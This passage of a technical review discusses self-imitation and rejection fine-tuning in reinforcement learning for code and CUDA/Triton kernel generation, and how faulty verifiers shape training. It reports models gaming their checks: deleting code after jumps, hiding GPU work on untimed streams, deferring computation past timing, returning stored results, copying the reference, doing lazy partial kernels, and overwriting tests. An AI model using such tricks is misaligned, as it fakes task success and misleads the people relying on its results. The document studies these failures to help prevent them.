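where $r_i$ is a candidate's reward, $p_i$ is its average log-probability per token and $a$ is a weight. The first part makes better candidates more likely than worse ones, and the second is a likelihood loss on the best candidate. The model sped up 2.8% of test programs, compared with 0.5% after supervised training alone. Duan and colleagues report no run without the likelihood loss, so its contribution is unknown. The best candidate may also be the human version, which makes this only partly self-imitation.

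An older paper, *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (Shypula, Yin and colleagues, 2021), compares imitation with reinforcement learning for training a small model to write faster assembly code than GCC does at a high optimisation setting. The imitation method, SILO, starts with the compiler's output as the target for each function. When the model finds a version that passes the tests and two formal verifiers and has a lower estimated cost, that version replaces the target. The model trains on the current targets with an ordinary likelihood loss. The comparison model started from the same pre-trained weights and used REINFORCE, with a penalty for incorrect programs.

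| Model | Faster functions that the verifiers accepted | Faster functions that people also judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| REINFORCE | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SILO | 8.3% | 5.9% |

SILO found far more genuine improvements, but nearly three in ten of the functions that the verifiers accepted were wrong. The most common trick was to delete code after a jump, which both verifiers handled badly. For example, one function checks whether a line begins with a full stop followed by a line ending. The model removed the second check, so the function always returned 0. Shypula and colleagues say that SILO, unlike REINFORCE, learned to apply such tricks to new programs.

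The comparison doesn't show that imitation encourages cheating more than reinforcement learning does, because REINFORCE learned very little. It was unstable at higher learning rates, so it ran with a learning-rate factor a fiftieth of SILO's, and it kept improving the same five or six validation programs. A better-tuned method might have found the same tricks. The result shows that training on verified successes offers no protection against cheating when the verifier is wrong, even if most targets are reliable compiler output. A false success is also hard to replace once it has become a target, because deleting code lowers the estimated cost.

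SILO could keep old successes because it scored them with a fixed estimate of processor cycles instead of a measured time. On a separate set of 25 small functions, REINFORCE found three improvements during training but its final model produced only one, while SILO found two and its final model produced both. Training on old successes should help a model retain them in this way, but the numbers are far too small to show that it does.

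*Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether imitating correct programs, without reinforcement learning, makes a model's code faster. Four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters each wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on either all of its own correct solutions or only the fastest quarter of them. Accuracy on the first attempt rose slightly, but the programs generally became slower and longer. Many of the longer ones contained extra function calls or example inputs.

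DPO on pairs of fast and slow solutions worked better, reducing running time by up to 6% on problems like those in training and up to 3% on others. Gee and colleagues explain that the likelihood loss reinforces the model's existing habits, including wordy code, and can't make slow programs less likely. Du and colleagues saw a similar difference between methods, although DPO did less well in their experiments. Supervised training and DPO soon stopped making programs faster, while GRPO kept improving them.

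A self-imitation term is only a small addition to a reinforcement learning loss that compares programs, so it should slow the model's programs much less than fine-tuning on successes alone would. Applying the term only to programs that are both correct and fast would remove some of its conflict with the speed reward. Choosing those programs would require reliable timings and a verifier that rejects programs that are fast only because they skip required work.

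## GPU kernels and successes that the verifier wrongly accepts

When a model writes code for graphics processors (GPUs), it is hard to time the code reliably and verify it strictly. A *kernel* is a routine that runs on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. The model receives a reference version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and has to write a kernel that gives the same results in less time. The verifier compares the outputs of the two versions on random inputs and then times both. Most teams test their models on KernelBench, which has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole neural networks. On a sequence, a kernel can save time by fusing several steps so that intermediate results never go back to main memory.

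### Fine-tuning on successes first

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 230-billion-parameter ByteDance model to write, test and time kernels over up to 150 turns. The kernels are in CUDA, the main language for programming Nvidia's GPUs. A wrong kernel earns −1 and a correct one earns 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel is also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it beats PyTorch's compiler by the same margin. The team's first attempt at reinforcement learning collapsed after 17 steps.

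They blame the rarity of CUDA code, which makes up less than 0.01% of pre-training data. The model therefore gives some of the tokens it needs probabilities of around one in a billion. PPO's ratio divides the training software's probability for a token by the sampling software's, and the two programs often round numbers differently. This hardly matters for a likely token. But if rounding turns one in a billion into five in a billion, the ratio is 5 before the policy has changed. PPO's clip doesn't limit a high ratio in a failed rollout, so the token's update there is five times the usual size.

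The team fixed this with a warm-up in several stages. They first used PPO to train the model to write a kernel in a single attempt. They then ran this model as an agent and kept only the runs that earned a positive reward, which included correct kernels that were no faster than PyTorch. They also discarded runs with redundant loops or invalid tool calls. They fine-tuned the policy on the remaining runs with the ordinary NLL loss, which they call *rejection fine-tuning*, and trained the value model on the sampled runs. After this warm-up, they started reinforcement learning on the full task, and training remained stable. The table gives results on KernelBench, with speedups as geometric means over correct kernels.

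| Version | Correct | Faster than PyTorch's compiler | Speedup over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Full method | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |
| Without rejection fine-tuning | 95.6% | 49.8% | 1.05 |
| Without pre-training the value model | 98.6% | 50.9% | 1.00 |
| With raw speedup as the reward | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |

Without rejection fine-tuning, the reward collapsed, entropy rose sharply, and the model's outputs became incoherent. In earlier experiments, likelihood training did most of its damage by reducing entropy too much. Here the policy risked becoming too diffuse, so a loss that concentrates probability was useful.

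The ablation probably overstates the effect on speed because the two versions without a warm-up stage had less training. Their scores come from the last test before each run collapsed. Pre-training the value model mattered about as much as fine-tuning on successes. Without this pre-training, the agent's runs grew extremely long and training also collapsed.

*Seed1.5-Thinking*, from the same company, found that starting from filtered samples lowered the final score in mathematics. The two results are compatible if the stage mainly teaches a model to write text that it would otherwise be very unlikely to produce. Before reinforcement learning begins, a large model has been trained on plenty of mathematics but very little CUDA.

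Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar stage in *CUDA-L1*. Their model repeatedly writes kernels and trains on those that run and match the reference. They found this more stable than REINFORCE with a baseline. Most attempts fail at this point in training, and the team suspects that the baseline causes instability by turning those failures into negative updates. The stage raised the number of tasks with a speedup of more than 1% from 50 to 175 out of 250, although kernels were not selected for speed. However, as Dai and colleagues point out, the model trained on the same KernelBench tasks it was tested on, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

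### A starting point compared with a lasting term

Rejection fine-tuning and a self-imitation term use the same loss on the same kind of text, but at different times. Rejection fine-tuning uses fixed text from one earlier policy, so it trains the model towards a particular way of working. This training stops when reinforcement learning begins, and the reward can then move the policy any distance from that way of working. A self-imitation term applies throughout reinforcement learning, but the behaviour it reinforces changes as the policy changes.

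A self-imitation term might not have prevented the run from collapsing after 17 steps. It can make rare tokens more likely only when they appear in correct rollouts, and the noisy ratios would already be disturbing the same updates. Fine-tuning, by contrast, raises the probabilities of rare tokens before any ratio enters the loss.

A fixed set of successes is also easier to check, because the trainer can apply slow tests, remove runs that reached the right result in a bad way, and look through samples by hand. With a loss term that trains on successes during reinforcement learning, whatever the automatic check accepts goes straight into the next update.

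*Kevin* trained QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, and the model eventually produced repetitive nonsense. KL penalties, the usual way to keep a model close to its starting point throughout training, slowed learning at 0.001 and 0.01 without making training more stable. Limiting the size of each gradient and changing how the loss handles length delayed the nonsense until about step 100. The model normally began its reasoning with "Okay," but strange variants such as "Okay Amigos" became more common about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared.

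### How kernels pass without doing the work

In the first CUDA-L1 training runs, 82 of 250 kernels exploited a flaw in the timer. A GPU can work on several queues of instructions, called streams, and the timer measured only the main one. The model learned to put work on other streams, where the timer didn't count it. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. After the team made the timer wait for every stream and added other safeguards, the final model's average speedup was 3.12-fold and its median was 1.42-fold.

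Other tricks postponed the computation until the correctness check, after timing had ended, or shrank the problem by changing settings such as the batch size. Some kernels returned a stored result from an earlier input, which was occasionally close enough to the right answer to pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked that each output was a real, fully computed array. They also compared outputs on 1,000 random inputs because they had found the usual five insufficient. *CUDA Agent* locked its test files and banned falling back to PyTorch's own functions, but it still used five inputs, so its filtered successes may have included some false ones.

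Li and colleagues also changed the training procedure. When the reward jumps, a second model checks the kernel for cheating, using similar past cases as examples. They also cap each normalised reward at 1.5 so that one very high reward can't dominate an update.

Suppose the reward is the speedup, without that limit, and a group of sixteen has ten failures with a reward of 0, five correct kernels with 1.1 and one false success with 18. GRPO gives the false success an advantage of 3.85 and each correct kernel −0.09, so training makes the correct kernels less likely. A self-imitation term with an effective weight of 0.2 would raise these advantages to 4.05 and 0.11. The term helps here because it ignores the size of the reward and the correct kernels outnumber the false success. But the false success still has by far the largest advantage, so the term doesn't replace limiting the reward or fixing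 the timer.

*Kevin* describes a worse case from early experiments, in which a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference, or wrote a broken kernel with code that ran the reference when the kernel failed. The task was too hard for this model, so these outputs were probably the only ones to receive any reward. GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, whether or not they are genuine.

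A self-imitation term would add to the damage here, especially with VAPO's averaging. Suppose 1% of rollouts are fake kernels that pass the verifier. If another 1% are genuine successes, half of the accepted kernels are fake, and VAPO's averaging gives each accepted kernel an extra weight of about 5. If 40% are genuine successes, only about 2% of the accepted kernels are fake, and the extra weight is about 0.24. The term therefore gives accepted kernels more weight when a larger share of them are fake. This can happen even when the verifier makes few errors overall, which supports the doubts of Xu and colleagues about accepted outputs.

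The *Kevin* team switched to a stronger starting model, which could earn rewards without exploiting the verifier. It still sometimes rewrote only an easy step and left the computationally intensive ones in PyTorch, so the team gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

*Dr. Kernel* treats such lazy optimisation as a separate problem. Its kernels are written in Triton, a higher-level GPU language. In one example, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of total GPU time, compared with 86.15% in a better solution. Like unchanged copies of a slow program, lazy kernels pass a correctness check, and a self-imitation term would reinforce them.

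Liu and colleagues dealt with cheating and laziness separately. To catch cheating, they recorded which kernels ran and rejected any answer whose Triton code never executed. Without this check, training stalled after about 50 steps. With it, their 14-billion-parameter model learned to cheat less, and the share of cheating answers on KernelBench's second level fell from about 20% to 3%.

To discourage kernels that do only a small part of the computation, they added the kernel's share of GPU time to the reward for correct answers. They also filtered the training data, discarding samples where that share was below 30% and keeping all those above 40% and some in between. Correcting the mismatch between sampling and training software made training steadier, but only the reward and filtering changes substantially raised the number of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. The same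 filter could be used to select which successes the model learns to reproduce through a self-imitation term.

### What verifier errors cost

A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how much a poor verifier hurts performance on grade-school mathematics, in a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model. One version of the verifier reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, and another checked only the format of the answer. Hou trained models with each verifier for 80 steps and scored them with the exact verifier. For comparison, Hou also used each verifier to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model.

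| Verifier | Accuracy after training | Share of training gain kept | Share of selection gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 44.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% | 57% |
| Format only | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% | under 1% |

The untrained model scored 18.3%. With only two training runs for each degraded verifier and one for the exact verifier, the loss from random reversals is too small to measure. The format check did far more damage. In the runs that used it, 97% of answers had the right format, so the model earned almost the maximum reward.

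The algebra explains why random reversals do so little harm. If the verifier reverses a share $\epsilon$ of its verdicts, and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$(1-2\epsilon)\,c+\epsilon$$

Correct answers receive higher rewards on average despite the verifier's errors. GRPO removes the constant offset and the change in scale that the errors introduce, leaving noise that grows with the error rate. With 30% of verdicts reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate validation set.

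A likelihood loss on fresh successes has the same protection on average. If 10% of the verifier's verdicts were reversed at random, about a third of the answers it accepted from the untrained model would be wrong. But the verifier would accept wrong answers in proportion to how often the policy gives them, so their effects on the policy would cancel out. In a replay buffer, these effects no longer cancel once the policy has changed. A model that has since learned to solve most problems would still train on old successes, about a third of which are wrong.

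Hou's reversals affect right and wrong answers equally, so they can't show which kind of error is worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines both kinds of error in $J$, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With random errors, the model should learn when $J$ is positive and collapse when it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists a direct comparison on programming tasks. The score was 20.8 with a clean verifier. With $J$ at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. False acceptances lowered the score more, though the difference is modest.

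The difference is much larger when the verifier's errors follow a pattern the policy can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format. The models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a clean verifier. Another verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

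The words had such different effects because "Certainly" fits at the start of a normal solution, whereas to use "python" the models wrote code-like text and then invented its output. Training on those responses replaced the arithmetic with guessing. The rate of false acceptances was low at the start but rose as the models learned the trick, so the low initial rate was not evidence that training would go well.

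False acceptances are not always this harmful. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment with ordinary leaky unit tests, in which the leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. The harm probably depends largely on whether the same trick works on many tasks. The flaw in the CUDA-L1 timer was dangerous because it applied to every kernel and the model could exploit it without making any of them faster. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) proposes identifying tasks with faulty tests before training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is less reassuring than its title suggests, because its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots.

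### Honest outputs that teach cheating

Even a perfect verifier may not stop a model from learning to cheat, because the model can learn it from the reasoning that leads to an honest answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini short programming tasks with the tests in the prompt. One test in each task was wrong, so a program could pass all of them only by treating a particular input as a special case. When given an extra instruction to pass the tests even if it had to do this, the model cheated 28% of the time.

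The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers inspected many by hand, removing two or three cheats that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 answers, with or without the extra instruction in the prompt. Training with the instruction reduced cheating on new tasks of the same kind, but training without it increased cheating, even though every training answer was honest.

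Their explanation is that the training text includes the model's reasoning, which the instruction had influenced. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one, a test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model noticed the mistake and considered adding a special case, then wrote a correct program. Training on such text without the instruction teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to, which can lead to cheating.

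The model may also have passed on a tendency to cheat through subtler patterns in its text, which would mostly affect copies of the same model. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But every model cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it, so subtle patterns can't be the whole explanation.

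The evidence is limited to one small set of tasks and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't try training on the programs without the reasoning, though this would have tested their explanation more directly. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

A normal self-imitation term trains on each answer with the same prompt that produced it. This matches the version of the experiment where cheating fell, so the result isn't evidence against the usual form of the term. The risk applies to recipes that sample with hints or special instructions and then remove them before training. Azarbal later reversed the idea, sampling answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under prompts that tolerate it.

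### When imitation locks in a flaw

When rollouts are fresh and rewards are only 0 or 1, a self-imitation term mostly strengthens what reinforcement learning is already doing. If a trick passes the verifier more often than correct solutions do, both the term and reinforcement learning favour the trick. With VAPO's averaging, the term can entrench a flaw faster in the early case from *Kevin*, where successes are rare and many are false.

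Self-imitation can also do harm once nearly every rollout benefits from a flaw in the verifier. One of the verifiers that Egashira and colleagues tested accepted answers that were only close to correct. By about step 50 it accepted nearly everything, and training stalled because almost all rollouts had the same reward. A self-imitation term would still update the policy at that point and, as on fully solved prompts, would tend to narrow the range of answers it produces. If the verifier were then repaired, it would have fewer good answers to reward.

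Stored successes are the riskiest, because they show how often a trick worked but not how often it failed. Suppose a trick passes half the time, honest work passes 80% of the time, and the policy tries each equally often. Policy gradient then shifts the policy towards honest work. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that their models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. But a buffer filled at the start holds five tricks for every eight honest successes, and a model that fits it exactly will use the trick 38% of the time, however long it trains. If the trainer refills the buffer from the new policy, the trick's share drops to 28% after the next round and keeps falling, much as the share of spurious programs falls when a model can test them on more questions.

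Supervised training before reinforcement learning may also make a flaw in the verifier more damaging, but the evidence is limited. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which models could overwrite their own tests. Two of the six models that had supervised fine-tuning first did so, and their real performance collapsed. Of the eight trained with reinforcement learning alone, two overwrote their tests, but their real performance only levelled off.

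Imitation and plain reinforcement learning differ most after a team repairs its verifier. New rollouts that use a trick that fooled the old verifier earn less, so reinforcement learning begins to remove the trick, as happened in *Dr. Kernel*. But a buffer of past successes keeps the old verdicts. If the 82 kernels that fooled the CUDA-L1 timer had gone into such a buffer, training on them with a likelihood loss would have kept reinforcing their trick until someone ran them through the corrected timer.
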